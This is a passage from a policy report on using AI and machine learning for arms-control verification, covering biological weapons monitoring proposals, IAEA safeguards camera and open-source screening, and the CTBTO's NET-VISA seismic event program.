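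Pharmaceutical manufacturers already use AI to flag unusual readings, according to the SIPRI paper *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026). These manufacturers want their software to find faults, but a state that was cheating could try to evade detection by running the harmful strain while the software was learning what was normal, or by using a factory that nobody was monitoring. Contamination, a mutation or a legitimate change of product could also set off the alarm. UNIDIR describes VERIBIO's research as early-stage, and the researchers would have to measure how often these ordinary events cause false alarms before inspectors could rely on it.

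### Mapping routes to a weapon

VERTIC, a London non-profit that specialises in treaty verification, and King's College London studied what monitors should look for, using a method borrowed from nuclear safeguards, in which IAEA analysts map the ways a state could obtain material for a bomb. The researchers invented biological weapons scenarios and traced each one from acquiring an agent to turning it into a weapon. They identified "observables", the signs that each step might leave, and assessed which monitoring measures could detect them. Large-scale production, for example, might show up in purchases of the nutrients that microbes grow in.

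The researchers tested the existing confidence-building reports against these scenarios and found practical gaps. According to Lentzos (2025), in *Statement on Biological Weapons*, the study also found that satellite images and other remote sensing, open-source analysis and microbial forensics could strengthen monitoring, but that no single measure could ensure compliance. Government experts had reached the same conclusion three decades earlier, when the technology was much weaker.

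The maps could make AI monitoring more useful by providing a list of observables to prioritize, since software that looks for anything unusual will flag many harmless changes. The scenarios were hypothetical, though, and a state could take a route that nobody had mapped.

### A digital exercise

Governments have traditionally tested verification measures through physical exercises such as mock inspections. In UNIDIR's *Panelists' Recommendations*, Cassidy Nelson proposed a digital exercise in which States Parties would use AI to search open sources and trade data for simulated violations, without having to visit a laboratory.

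Smith and colleagues describe using AI to detect biological weapons programmes as largely untested. In an exercise to test it, one team could invent a secret weapons programme and plant its traces, such as purchases, job advertisements and scientific papers, among real records. A second team would search with AI and a third without it. Organisers could then count how many planted traces each team found and how many innocent institutions it flagged. The result would depend on how realistic the planted traces were, and a real government would try to hide its programme's traces. Even so, the exercise would produce evidence that the field lacks.

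#### How many alarms would be false

A screening tool can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose that software searches open-source and trade data on 10,000 laboratories and factories, ten of which are hiding weapons work. If it flags 90% of the violators and 5% of the others, it will flag nine violators and about 500 compliant sites. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

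| | Sites | Calculation | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding weapons work | 10 | 10 × 0.90 | 9 |
| Innocent | 9,990 | 9,990 × 0.05 | about 500 |
| Total | 10,000 | | about 509 |

If 10 of 10,000 sites were guilty, about 98% of the 509 alarms would be false. The likelihood ratio, a measure from chemical forensics, gives the same result. Here it is 18, which raises the odds that a flagged site is guilty from 10:9,990 to about 1:56. Following up every alarm would take more than twice as many visits as the 210 industry inspections the OPCW approved for 2026.

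Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching more violators. Software that caught all ten violators would add one true alarm, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about ten false alarms alongside the nine true ones. A second, independent check with the original error rates would leave about eight true alarms and 25 false ones. But the checks might not be independent. For example, a company developing a vaccine for a new disease might buy unusual equipment and hire unusual specialists, so both checks could flag it for the same innocent reason.

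### AI as support for inspectors

These figures are a reason not to treat an alarm as an accusation, but the software could still help analysts decide where to look. In the example, it would narrow 10,000 sites to 509 and keep nine of the ten violators. Analysts could then rule out many of the false alarms by reading about the sites, without travelling.

*How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, an article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, proposes using AI to compare reports, budgets, patents and publications across languages and years, much faster than human analysts could. The results would serve only as leads. A government whose laboratory the system flagged would receive the reasoning and have time to reply in writing. If questions remained, states could use the consultations already provided for in Article V of the convention. None of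 this requires a new treaty. The article suggests a one-year voluntary pilot, which governments would judge partly by how many questions it helped to resolve and whether users found it fair.

Such a pilot would show whether diplomats found the system useful, but a digital exercise would better test whether it could catch a violator. The data would also be uneven, because 74 of the 113 States Parties that submitted confidence-building reports restricted access to them. Software that relied on the public reports would cover only 39 countries, about a fifth of the treaty's members, and would tend to flag problems in the most open ones.

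Smith and colleagues suggest a less contentious use, in which a government runs the software on its own draft report to find inconsistencies before submitting it. No state had used AI for BWC reporting when they wrote in March 2026. They also note that laboratory inspectors still compare inventories, access logs and equipment records largely by hand. Software could do much of this before a visit and give inspectors a short list of discrepancies to ask about.

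### The right to enter

The BWC gives inspectors no legal right to enter a laboratory, and software cannot create one. A government could ignore an alarm from the software or respond with a reassuring letter. Other states could complain to the UN Security Council, but any of its five permanent members could veto action. Lentzos argues that AI can "augment, but not replace" declarations, consultation and, when necessary, on-site assessment.

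Verification also requires access to data, and the most informative records, such as a factory's readings or a laboratory's access logs, are inside the institutions that inspectors want to check. VERIBIO's method would need a company's cooperation or a law requiring it. Without such access, software would have to rely mainly on what governments and companies choose to publish, which a cheating state could falsify.

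Access would also protect innocent institutions. In the illustrative example, about 500 would come under suspicion, and many could not clear themselves with documents alone. Even an inspection might not settle the matter, because a sterilised tank looks the same whatever it last contained. The International Science Council (2025) recommends combining off-site surveillance with proportionate on-site measures. This seems the sounder approach, since software can help inspectors choose among thousands of sites, and inspectors can ask about things that public data don't cover.

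### A working group on verification

The October 2025 draft from the BWC Working Group would leave these questions to a new working group, open to all States Parties. That group would develop compliance and verification measures, "including possible legally-binding measures". Its mandate would cover on-site and off-site methods, mandatory declarations, rapid investigation of alleged violations and the possible creation of a permanent organisation. The draft's verification section does not mention AI, but the group would consider scientific developments that could affect verification.

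Under the draft, the group would meet for 20 days a year, though that figure is still in brackets. It would adopt its report by consensus and submit it to the Eleventh Review Conference, expected in 2032, unless states called a special conference sooner. Delegations discussed paragraphs from the verification section again in February 2026, according to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), so the wording may have changed. The proposal is part of the same package as the science body, and a dispute over export controls could delay both.

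The draft also encourages states to try out verification measures with industry and send the results to the new group. A few governments interested in AI could run Nelson's exercise together without waiting for that group to exist, and publish the error rates so that negotiators have measured figures rather than assumed ones.

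## The IAEA's advisers and the use of AI in nuclear safeguards

The IAEA has a legal right to enter facilities and a steady flow of data from inside them, both of which the proposals for biology lack. In 2025 its staff carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, ran almost 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Inspectors struggle to review all the data, and the IAEA has begun using machine learning to help. Its safeguards agreements oblige it to "take full account of technological developments", and it draws on outside experts to do so.

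### Where outside expertise comes from

The IAEA's Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation is the closest counterpart to the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. The Director General appoints its members, who are specialists from member states, and consults them on how to carry out safeguards. In the 1990s the group's advice helped start the reforms that led to the additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. But it works in private and the IAEA does not normally publish the group's reports, so outsiders can't tell what the group has advised on AI.

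The IAEA gets most of its practical help through Member State Support Programmes. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the IAEA's annual report to member governments, reports 281 tasks under these programmes, run by 23 states and the European Commission. A government can pay for research, build equipment, open a nuclear plant for tests or training, or lend the IAEA a specialist while still paying their salary. The United States, China and Russia all have programmes. The IAEA gets working equipment this way, but depends on what governments choose to fund.

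To steer those choices, the safeguards department publishes a list of the capabilities it most needs, which it last revised fully in 2024 and planned to update in early 2026. In a separate two-year plan, it turns those needs into projects that governments can adopt. The department also holds Emerging Technologies Workshops, three-day meetings where its staff question outside experts, and a much larger symposium on safeguards every four years.

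The department chooses a workshop's subject, invites the speakers and edits the summary. Governments don't have to nominate the experts or approve the text, so a workshop is much quicker than an OPCW working group. The department also doesn't have to reply to the advice in public.

### Five years between workshops

The IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop*, the report of the January 2020 meeting, calls the workshops "biennial", but the IAEA held the first in February 2017, the second in January 2020 and the third in January 2025. It does not appear to have explained the longer gaps.

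The pandemic probably explains part of the longer gap. The 2020 workshop ended the day before the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 an international emergency, and a workshop in January 2022 would have fallen during a wave of infections. But the IAEA held its safeguards symposium later in 2022, more than two years before the next workshop.

Outside advice on AI continued in the meantime. In October 2021 the IAEA held a five-day online meeting on AI in nuclear science, with a working group on safeguards. Sokolov (2021), in *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification*, reported that the group concentrated on camera footage and spent fuel, and that accuracy and false alarms were problems in both. Language models got less attention. The department held its first workshop on them 26 months after the release of ChatGPT and had published a summary by August 2025, 32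 months after the release. The OPCW took 39 months to publish its study, which was far more detailed than the IAEA's eight-page summary.

### What the experts advised, and what the IAEA built

The 2020 workshop devoted one of its five sessions to AI for camera footage and another to images and other open sources. The speakers worried mostly about data. Olivier Salvado of CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, warned that clever algorithms could not make up for scarce or poor training data. Peter Klimek of the Medical University of Vienna said his team had spent more than 90% of a medical AI project preparing data. The IAEA's difficulty was partly legal, because footage from nuclear plants is confidential and the agency had no standard agreement with states on using it to train software. Participants advised starting with a small problem the department knew it could solve, in countries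 willing to help.

| Suggestion in January 2020 | Position by mid-2025 |
|---|---|
| Try AI on a small, well-understood camera problem | The IAEA had authorised image analysis at seven Canadian facilities and validated it for one in Japan |
| Give inspectors a tool for labelling images as they review them | IAEA staff still called labelling an open challenge in 2022; the European Commission was supplying a tool for training models |
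| Use simulated footage, or declassify old footage | The 2025 workshop again suggested trying artificial training data |
| Form a small AI team drawn from several divisions | No public sign of one; the 2025 workshop again recommended mixed teams |
| Hold a contest for AI that analyses satellite images | No public sign of one; the 2025 workshop suggested internal benchmarks |

The IAEA followed the workshop's main piece of advice, but the department was already working on learning algorithms for cameras when the workshop met, so the workshop deserves little credit for the idea. There is less evidence of progress on the other suggestions. Money and staffing may be part of the reason. *IAEA safeguards staying ahead of the game* (2019), a report from VCDNP, a non-proliferation research centre in Vienna, listed "chronic underfunding" and the rotation of inspectors among the administrative challenges.

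Thirty outside experts spoke at the January 2025 workshop, which dealt only with AI. The IAEA's summary, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, repeats the advice to start small. Participants thought small, specialised models were often more reliable than general ones and easier to inspect. They suggested linking a language model's answers to source documents, and trying models that handle both text and images to spot unexpected movements in camera footage. By mid-2025 the department had introduced an offline chatbot and software for reading paper declarations, which the OPCW has only been advised to try.

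Some of the 2025 advice dated quickly. According to the summary, AI "does not reason but generates patterns from data", but the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model trained to work through problems in steps, a week before the workshop opened, and OpenAI had released a similar model the previous September. At the current rate the next workshop might not meet until about 2030, so the department needs a quicker way to correct such judgements.

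### How software screens camera footage

Inspectors review surveillance footage to confirm that what happened at a plant matches what its operator declared. Most of the footage shows nothing relevant. At some complex facilities, an inspector needs several working days to review one month of video, according to *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*. The paper covers an early version of the AI system that the IAEA developed with two US national laboratories, Brookhaven and Sandia.

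Older review software flags any change in the scene, which can produce many false alarms. The newer software looks for particular objects. The developers began with casks, the heavy containers that hold spent nuclear fuel, because there is a lot of footage of casks moving from cooling ponds to dry storage at Canadian-designed CANDU reactors.

1. **Recording.** Cameras watch places such as a pond or a storage hall. Some send their images to the IAEA's offices, and inspectors collect the rest on site.
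2. **Finding the cask.** A model trained on labelled pictures examines each new image, marks anything that looks like a cask and gives its confidence in the match.
3. **Following the movement.** In tests, a second model used the order of the images to work out whether a cask was entering or leaving the pond.
4. **Preparing the review.** Servers can process images as they arrive, so the results are ready when an inspector opens the review software.
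5. **Checking the declaration.** The inspector looks at the flagged events and compares them with the operator's records. A cask movement that the operator did not declare needs an explanation, and so does a declared movement that the cameras did not record.

#### The published figures

*Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* describes the time saved as substantial but does not give the number of hours or the rate of missed events. The closest figure to a detection rate is a mean average precision of 92.9% on 475 images, reported in *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity*. This measure combines the share of the software's detections that were right with the share of real casks it found, so it does not mean the software found 92.9% of the casks. A moving cask usually appears in several images, which gives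 the software more than one chance to detect it.

Euratom, the EU's nuclear inspectorate, has published results for a tool built by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. The tool reduced the events that inspectors had to check from 700 to 11 over six months, according to the centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). The centre says the tool still spots "everything that matters", but does not say how many real events the tests included.

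Even if all 11 events were real and the tool found every one, that would be weak evidence, because a tool that misses 24% of events would still catch all 11 about one time in twenty. Testers would need about 300 real events without a miss to rule out a miss rate of 1% with the same confidence. Euratom could collect that many by running the tool on old footage from many plants, and it may have done so, since the centre describes a lengthy period of testing with inspectors.

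Even a test on 300 ordinary cask movements would not show whether the software could detect deliberate deception. A state diverting fuel might use a container of a different shape, which a model trained on casks could miss and the old motion detector would flag. At the 2020 workshop, Saimir Baci, who had worked on self-driving cars, said that algorithms also struggle to tell a rare event from an entirely new kind of behaviour. Keeping the old detector running alongside the new one would reduce some of this risk but produce some false alarms. The IAEA plans to add the Commission's tool to its own review software as a second, complementary detector. A diversion would go unnoticed only if seals, radiation monitors and the plant's accounts also failed to reveal it.

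### How software sorts open sources

Cameras cover only places that a state has declared. To look for secret work, analysts study scientific papers, news, trade data and satellite images. The IAEA acquired more than 2,800 satellite images in 2025. Software now collects many text sources automatically and helps analysts decide which ones to read first.

A typical system of this kind learns from items that analysts have already marked as relevant or irrelevant. It scores each new item, such as an institute's first paper on a metal used in centrifuges, by how closely it resembles the relevant ones. Analysts read the highest-scoring items and confirm or reject them. The team evaluating a state then compares the confirmed items with the state's declarations, inspection results and environmental samples. The IAEA has said little about its own models. It counts how many automatically collected items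 analysts judge relevant, and it reports gains in efficiency and effectiveness without giving figures.

That count rewards software for what it finds but doesn't measure what it leaves out. If analysts label only the items the software shows them, the next version will learn mainly from those items. A kind of clue that no analyst has labeled before could then stay near the bottom of the list indefinitely.

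Analysts could check for relevant items that the software wrongly discards by reading a sample of the rejects, as lawyers do when software sifts documents for a court case. Suppose the software discards 100,000 items in a month, and analysts read 1,000 of them at random and find two that matter. The best estimate would be about 200 relevant items among those discarded, although the true number could be anywhere from a few dozen to around 700. The checks would take up some of the time the software saves, but they would let analysts estimate its miss rate. No public document says whether the IAEA does this.

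### Who draws the conclusions

According to *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, AI "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions". This is a public statement of principle, but it is unclear how binding it is, because it appears among the workshop's insights and the department was still preparing its internal AI policy at the time. Staff evaluate each state, committees from several divisions review the evaluations, and the IAEA reports its conclusions every year to its Board of Governors.

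In remarks summarised by Citizen Portal, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi rejected the idea that the agency blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform" and said that AI helps to filter and order sources. In July 2026 he said that people must keep the final decision as AI develops, according to the Russian news agency РИА Новости (*Гросси призвал при развитии ИИ оставить решения за человеком*, 2026).

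The rule makes sense because a finding that a state has cheated can lead to sanctions or worse, and governments would not accept one that nobody could explain. But the rule covers only the final conclusion, and the software Grossi describes filters sources much earlier. An analyst who finds no sign of secret work has therefore relied on the software's choice of sources, even if the software never suggested a conclusion.

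The worry is less serious for cameras. The IAEA can keep the footage and look at it again, and the operator's declarations give inspectors a partial check. If an operator declares 12 cask movements and the software finds 11, the inspector knows something is wrong. Open sources have no such total, because nobody knows how many clues to a secret programme exist.

Analysts could never read everything, so they have always filtered their material. A keyword search also hides whatever doesn't match. Inspectors get tired after hours of static footage. A fair test would compare the software with the people and methods it replaces. In the safeguards chapter of *Artificial Intelligence for Accelerating Nuclear Applications, Science, and Technology* (Brown, 2022), an IAEA publication, Meirose and Finker of the IAEA cite research in which machine learning helped people, especially novices, find important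 objects in images. They also warn that a missed event could have "grave consequences for safeguards", and want more accurate software before the IAEA relies on it.

The IAEA has a legitimate reason not to publish miss rates, since a state planning to cheat would want to know them. It could still tell governments that it measures them, and how often. The 2025 workshop recommended quality checks on AI outputs, but these would only catch false alarms. To find misses, the IAEA would have to sample what the software rejected. A rule requiring this would protect human judgement better than a ban on machine-written conclusions would on its own.

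### The November 2026 symposium

The IAEA opened its 15th safeguards symposium in Vienna on 9 November 2026, with about 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries. Massimo Aparo, the head of the safeguards department, who had also opened the 2020 workshop, urged policymakers, industry and others to keep the system resilient. He pointed to progress since 2022 in designing new nuclear technology to be easier to inspect. Madden (2026) had announced in *Viewpoint* an evening for the nuclear industry and a training day on new reactor designs.

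The IAEA's *Symposium on International Safeguards 2026* (2026), the planned programme as of February, includes AI in three places. It lists the use of AI under innovation, oversight of AI tools over their lifetime under resilience, and rules for technologies that "could undermine safeguards", such as AI and 3D printing, under shared responsibility. Xinhua's account of the opening does not mention AI, and the IAEA does not seem to have published the results of the AI sessions by early December. A meeting of this size is good for exchanging experience, but it isn't designed to produce agreed advice.

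### AI as a proliferation risk

The third agenda item is unusual, because nearly everything the IAEA has published about AI in safeguards treats it as a tool. The 2025 workshop summary has one short point on the possibility that a state could use AI to help produce nuclear material, including in enrichment and reprocessing, the steps that yield material for a bomb. It says that preventing misuse will take cooperation between policymakers and industry, but does not estimate how much AI would help such a state. The Director General's report to governments that August discussed AI only as a way to improve the IAEA's work.

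The workshops paid more attention to false information. In 2020 the organisers showed participants fake videos of real people, made from as little as one photograph, and in 2025 experts warned that AI made disinformation possible on a new scale. This directly threatens the open-source work, because someone could invent papers or images to incriminate a rival, or publish so much plausible material that the real clues are harder to find. A filter that ranks items by resemblance to past clues might put the forgeries near the top.

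AI does little to weaken the IAEA's accounting for declared nuclear material. It could have a greater effect on how long a state needs to make its own nuclear material. The IAEA already estimates that time through acquisition path analysis, a method that VERTIC and King's College London borrowed for biological weapons.

The routes that IAEA staff consider for each state include diverting declared plutonium, misusing a declared enrichment plant and building a secret one. Staff estimate how long each would take and classify it as near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) or long term. They set higher detection goals for quicker routes and more sensitive materials, and choose inspections and other checks to meet them. Specialists from 13 states and the European Commission helped the IAEA define a model secret plant, with standard times for processing a significant quantity,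 roughly the amount of material needed for one bomb. Staff also consider the equipment, industry and knowledge that a state would need.

New technology can make these estimates wrong. Participants in the 2020 workshop examined 3D printing for this reason, after hearing that a Canadian team had printed samples of thorium fuel on a $5,000 machine, though uranium fuel was still difficult to print. They thought the existing assumptions would hold in the near term but needed frequent review. They also noted that AI combined with printing might produce new designs for sensitive parts. In a poll, 49% chose rethinking acquisition path analysis as the most promising response, and 29% chose export controls.

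The IAEA did revise the method, in a project that began in 2019 and led to a new internal procedure in 2024. The aim was consistency between states, and the IAEA's public description of the revision mentions neither 3D printing nor AI. By mid-2025, staff had applied the new procedure to 45 states, all of them states where the IAEA had already concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The IAEA was still adapting the procedure for states without that conclusion, where a shorter route to a bomb would be most worrying.

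Even modest help from AI could change the estimates. Suppose staff think a state would need 30 months to build and run a secret enrichment plant, and AI help with design and troubleshooting cuts this to 22. The route would move from medium term to near term, and the IAEA would have to set a higher detection goal and perhaps inspect more often. Nobody has published a measurement of such an effect. The specialists who helped set the standard times could repeat the exercise using current AI models, under the same support programme, and the IAEA could then decide whether its two-year line is still in the right place.

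## Machine learning in nuclear test monitoring

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs a worldwide network to detect nuclear tests. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions and opened for signature in 1996, but it can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. By August 2025, 35 had done so, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). Until the treaty enters into force, a preparatory commission does the work, with 340 staff and a 2025 budget of $139 million.

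The CTBTO took a machine-learning method from university researchers and put it into daily use. Enough test results are public to follow how that happened and how long it took.

### Linking signals into events

The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified stations out of a planned 321. Some record vibrations in the ground, some pick up sound in the oceans, and some pick up very low-pitched sound in the air. Others collect radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. Data from 22 stations helped locate the first, in 2006, and data from 189 helped locate the last, in 2017. The Namibian Broadcasting Corporation (2026) reported that Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, has said the network can detect explosions equivalent to 500 tons of TNT or more. The Hiroshima bomb was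 about 30 times that size.

Most of the events that the network records are earthquakes. The International Data Centre, the CTBTO's processing hub in Vienna, handles the seismic and sound signals in three stages:

1. Software at the centre watches the signal from each station and records a "detection" when the signal rises far enough above its recent average. It notes the arrival time, direction and strength.
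2. A second program works out which detections at different stations came from the same event, and estimates where and when the event happened and how large it was. It issues lists one, four and six hours after the signals arrive.
3. Analysts correct the six-hour list. They delete false events, separate events that the software has merged and add ones it missed. Events that enough stations recorded go into the official bulletin for governments.

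Governments decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test.

Linking in stage 2 is difficult because one earthquake produces several kinds of wave, which travel at different speeds through uneven rock. As many as 90% of detections are noise. The linking program, Global Association, dates from the 1990s. Procopio, Young and Lewis, in *Using Machine Learning to Improve the Efficiency and Effectiveness*, counted 421,244 possible events that automatic processing produced between 1999 and 2009, about 118 a day. They judged the final bulletin excellent but found that it took a great deal of analysts' time.

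### An open conference and a data set

The treaty commits its members to cooperate in improving verification. The CTBTO held scientific symposia in 2006 and 2009 and has run an open conference every two years since 2011. Its officials call this series a "technology foresight initiative". The 2025 conference drew more than 2,100 participants.

In March 2009, while preparing for that year's symposium, the CTBTO held a workshop on what machine learning could do for the data centre. The workshop led to a trial of a new linking method and to the virtual Data Exploitation Centre, a platform that gives outside researchers free access to specified monitoring data under contract. At the end of 2025, the platform had 28 active contracts, with 60 users in 13 countries.

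The June 2009 symposium had more than two hundred posters, according to CTBTO's *International Scientific Studies Conference* (2009), and data mining was among the new fields presented. Several groups were trying different methods. In *Supervised Classification Methods for Seismic Phase Identification* (Schneider, Given and colleagues, 2010), for example, Carnegie Mellon University and CTBTO staff worked together to sort detections by type of wave. The CTBTO followed up with a report on possible projects arising from the symposium, which covers the data platform and a data-mining initiative (CTBTO, 2011).

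The team working on the linking problem included Nimar Arora and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley. The data centre gave the team three months of data, about 660 gigabytes, and the preparatory commission paid part of the cost. The researchers needed neither a government nomination nor an advisory board's recommendation of the subject.

### How NET-VISA works

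The team's program, NET-VISA (Network Processing Vertically Integrated Seismic Analysis), is Bayesian, meaning it starts with an estimate of how likely something is in general and updates that estimate with each piece of evidence. Global Association tries combinations of detections that could fit together, whereas NET-VISA calculates what each station should have recorded if a particular event had happened and compares that with what the station recorded.

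1. The program learns from past earthquakes where events are likely. It also reserves a small probability, 0.1% in the first version, for an event anywhere on Earth, because a state could test a weapon where earthquakes never happen.
2. It learns how each station behaves, including how often it detects an event of a given size and distance, how far arrival times usually stray from the prediction, and how much noise it reports.
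3. The search begins by treating every detection as noise. It then picks a detection, traces it back to a possible source and proposes an event near there.
4. It links detections to the events that best explain them and tries small changes to each event's position, time and magnitude.
5. It deletes any event with a score below one.

The score is a ratio. It divides the probability of the observations if the event happened by their probability if there was no event and the linked detections were all noise. It also takes into account how common such events are. For a station that would detect the event with probability *p*, the contribution for each type of wave is:

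- *p* × (probability of the measurements from a real event ÷ their probability as noise), if the station recorded the wave
- 1 − *p*, if it recorded nothing

A missing detection therefore counts as evidence. If a station near the supposed event would detect it 90% of the time but recorded nothing, the score falls to a tenth of its value. If a distant station would detect it only 5% of the time, a missing detection multiplies the score by just 0.95. Global Association did not use missing detections, which is one reason NET-VISA did better on events with stations on only one side.

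A program that expects earthquakes where they usually happen might overlook a nuclear test where earthquakes are rare. CTBTO staff checked this with North Korea's 2013 test. The explosion scored 821.5 on the program's logarithmic scale, and its unusual location lowered the score by only 12.7. This is reassuring for an explosion that many stations record, but a much weaker test with few detections would have a smaller margin, so its location could matter more.

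### The tests against the old system

Arora, Russell and colleagues published the first comparison of Global Association and NET-VISA in 2010, in *Global seismic monitoring as probabilistic inference*. They counted an event on the analysts' corrected list as found if the software placed it within five degrees (about 550 kilometres) and 50 seconds of the listed location and time. Of the 832 events the analysts had confirmed over seven days, Global Association missed about 250 and NET-VISA about 115. The two programs had similar proportions of false events and similar average location errors, at around 100 kilometres.

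The researchers set aside one week of data for validation, the stage at which developers usually adjust a method, and another for the final test. They reported results from the validation week, which could make NET-VISA look better than it was. The data centre's own figures from July 2018 to July 2019 largely remove that doubt.

| Measure | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' events missed, seven days, 2010 paper | 30.3% | 13.7% |
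| Official bulletin's events missed, 2018–19 | 30.3% | 13.6% |
| Automatic events not in the official bulletin, 2018–19 | 55.9% | 52.5% |

NET-VISA more than halved the number of missed events but did little to reduce false ones. The last row overstates the false-event problem for both programs, because the official bulletin leaves out real events that too few stations recorded.

The comparison standard is also flawed because analysts start from the automatic list, so an event that both the software and the analysts overlook never counts as a miss. By 2018 analysts were also reviewing extra events from NET-VISA, and any they confirmed went into the bulletin that the CTBTO then used to score NET-VISA. Independent earthquake catalogues avoid both problems. The 2010 paper used 33 events that a denser American network had recorded in the continental United States. The CTBTO's analysts had found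 four of them, and NET-VISA found those four and four more. In a later test on all of 2013, NET-VISA also found more of the precisely located events in an international catalogue than either Global Association or the analysts did.

NET-VISA has been evaluated almost entirely on earthquakes, since only North Korea has set off nuclear explosions since 1998. These evaluations don't measure how well it would find a test that a government had tried to hide, for instance by exploding a small device in a large cavity to muffle the blast. Evaluations of the IAEA's camera software have the same gap.

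### Sixteen years to replace a program

Analysts began using NET-VISA in January 2018, almost nine years after the workshop, though two of them had tried it from July 2017. At first the centre used it only as a supplement: analysts finished reviewing the old list, then pressed a button to see events that only NET-VISA had found. In one five-day trial, NET-VISA produced 177 such events. Analysts accepted 75 of them, and 33 qualified for the official bulletin.

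Replacing Global Association took much longer. *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, 2023) was still reporting tests of the full processing chain. In 2025 Working Group B, the body through which governments oversee the verification work, approved NET-VISA's list as the analysts' new starting point. CTBTO described this as a major advance in automated detection.

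#### What helped

The researchers had a narrow task. NET-VISA took the same detections as the old program and produced the same kind of list, so the centre could run both side by side without changing anything else. A more ambitious sister project, which would have skipped the detection stage and worked directly on the raw signals, shows how much this compatibility mattered. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reported location errors four times smaller than those of existing systems, but by 2020 the method was still at the research stage.

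The analysts had also been producing labelled data for years as part of their normal work. In 2013 alone they confirmed 42,782 events. Developers and staff could score any new version against that record, and when they tuned NET-VISA they agreed to penalize a false event a tenth as heavily as a missed one.

Analysts kept the final say, so a bad suggestion only took up a little of their time. Arora and Russell also stayed with the project. They co-wrote *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA to Incorporate Long Term Priors* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025), which described the version that governments were considering.

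#### What slowed it

The first version handled only seismic signals, and the centre needed a version that also handled sound in water and air. Staff then had to build an interface for analysts and improve how the new program handled nearby events. There was little pressure to hurry, because the old program had detected every North Korean test, and a replacement that missed the next one would have been a serious embarrassment.

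NET-VISA also relearned the network's behaviour every week from the previous 60 days of analysts' results. This kept it current, but the same signals could produce different events in different months. Shashkin and colleagues proposed learning from five to ten years of data and keeping the learned settings fixed for a year or more. The version that Working Group B approved uses these long-term settings.

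The last seven years of waiting probably led to few missed events, because analysts were already seeing NET-VISA's suggestions. A comparison of 1,200 days before and after January 2018 found 4.6% more events in the analysts' list afterward, about seven a day. The gain was small for a program that halves the misses, probably because analysts had already been finding most of the missing events by hand. The delay did add to their work, since they had to review two lists. Using NET-VISA's list from the start should save some of that work.

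### What chemistry and biology lack

The CTBTO's monitoring works because signatories host the stations, pay for the data centre and let the centre share data. Legal power does not explain the difference between nuclear test monitoring and the chemical and biological weapons regimes. Those treaties have been in force for decades, while the CTBTO can't carry out on-site inspections until its own treaty enters into force.

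The OPCW also has some of the data needed to test machine learning. Where it kept the originals of declarations that staff typed in by hand, it could measure how often a reading program makes mistakes by comparing the program's output with the correct entries. Declarations are confidential, so outside researchers couldn't easily help, though the OPCW could give them invented ones to practise on. Programs that identify chemicals from their spectra can also be checked against known answers, but examples of warfare agents are scarce. Predictions of the toxicity of new agents are harder to check, because no responsible laboratory will make thousands of poisons to test them.

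The CTBTO has also worked with the same researchers for far longer than the OPCW's AI Research Challenge allowed. The Challenge contracts lasted a year, while Arora's team took about 21 months to publish a first comparison after the workshop.

Machine learning faces a more basic problem in monitoring for biological weapons, which is the lack of comparable training data. Earthquakes and underground explosions both send waves through the same rock to the same stations, so tens of thousands of earthquakes a year provide useful training data for detecting nuclear tests. Ordinary vaccine factories don't provide equivalent data for finding a secret weapons programme, which might leave quite different traces. There is also no list of confirmed violations for measuring how many the software misses, and no independent catalogue for checking such a list.

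False alarms also do much more harm in biology. More than half of NET-VISA's events do not reach the official bulletin, which is tolerable because an analyst in Vienna can discard a false one without accusing anybody. The BWC has no analysts to check an alarm about a laboratory before anyone comes under suspicion. Cassidy Nelson's digital exercise could supply some labelled cases, but a model's good score on simulated violations would predict its performance on real ones less reliably than NET-VISA's score on earthquakes predicts its performance on explosions.

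## AI safety institutes and scientific panels on AI

The CTBTO took 16 years to bring NET-VISA from a workshop to full daily use. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, spent four days in November 2026 testing a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released the model on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), and the institute published its results on 1 December.

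Other countries have similar institutes, and a ten-member network has formed. Governments also receive a yearly report from independent scientists and, since July 2026, the work of a UN panel. Both summarise existing research and do not test models. Hardly any of these bodies can make a company cooperate.

### The UK institute

Britain set up the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. The government hires its researchers, and no other country nominates them or approves what they publish, so the institute avoids the steps that slow the OPCW. The government can also reorganize it more easily. In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham dismantled the science department that housed it. A new AI Taskforce that reports directly to him took over the institute, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026).

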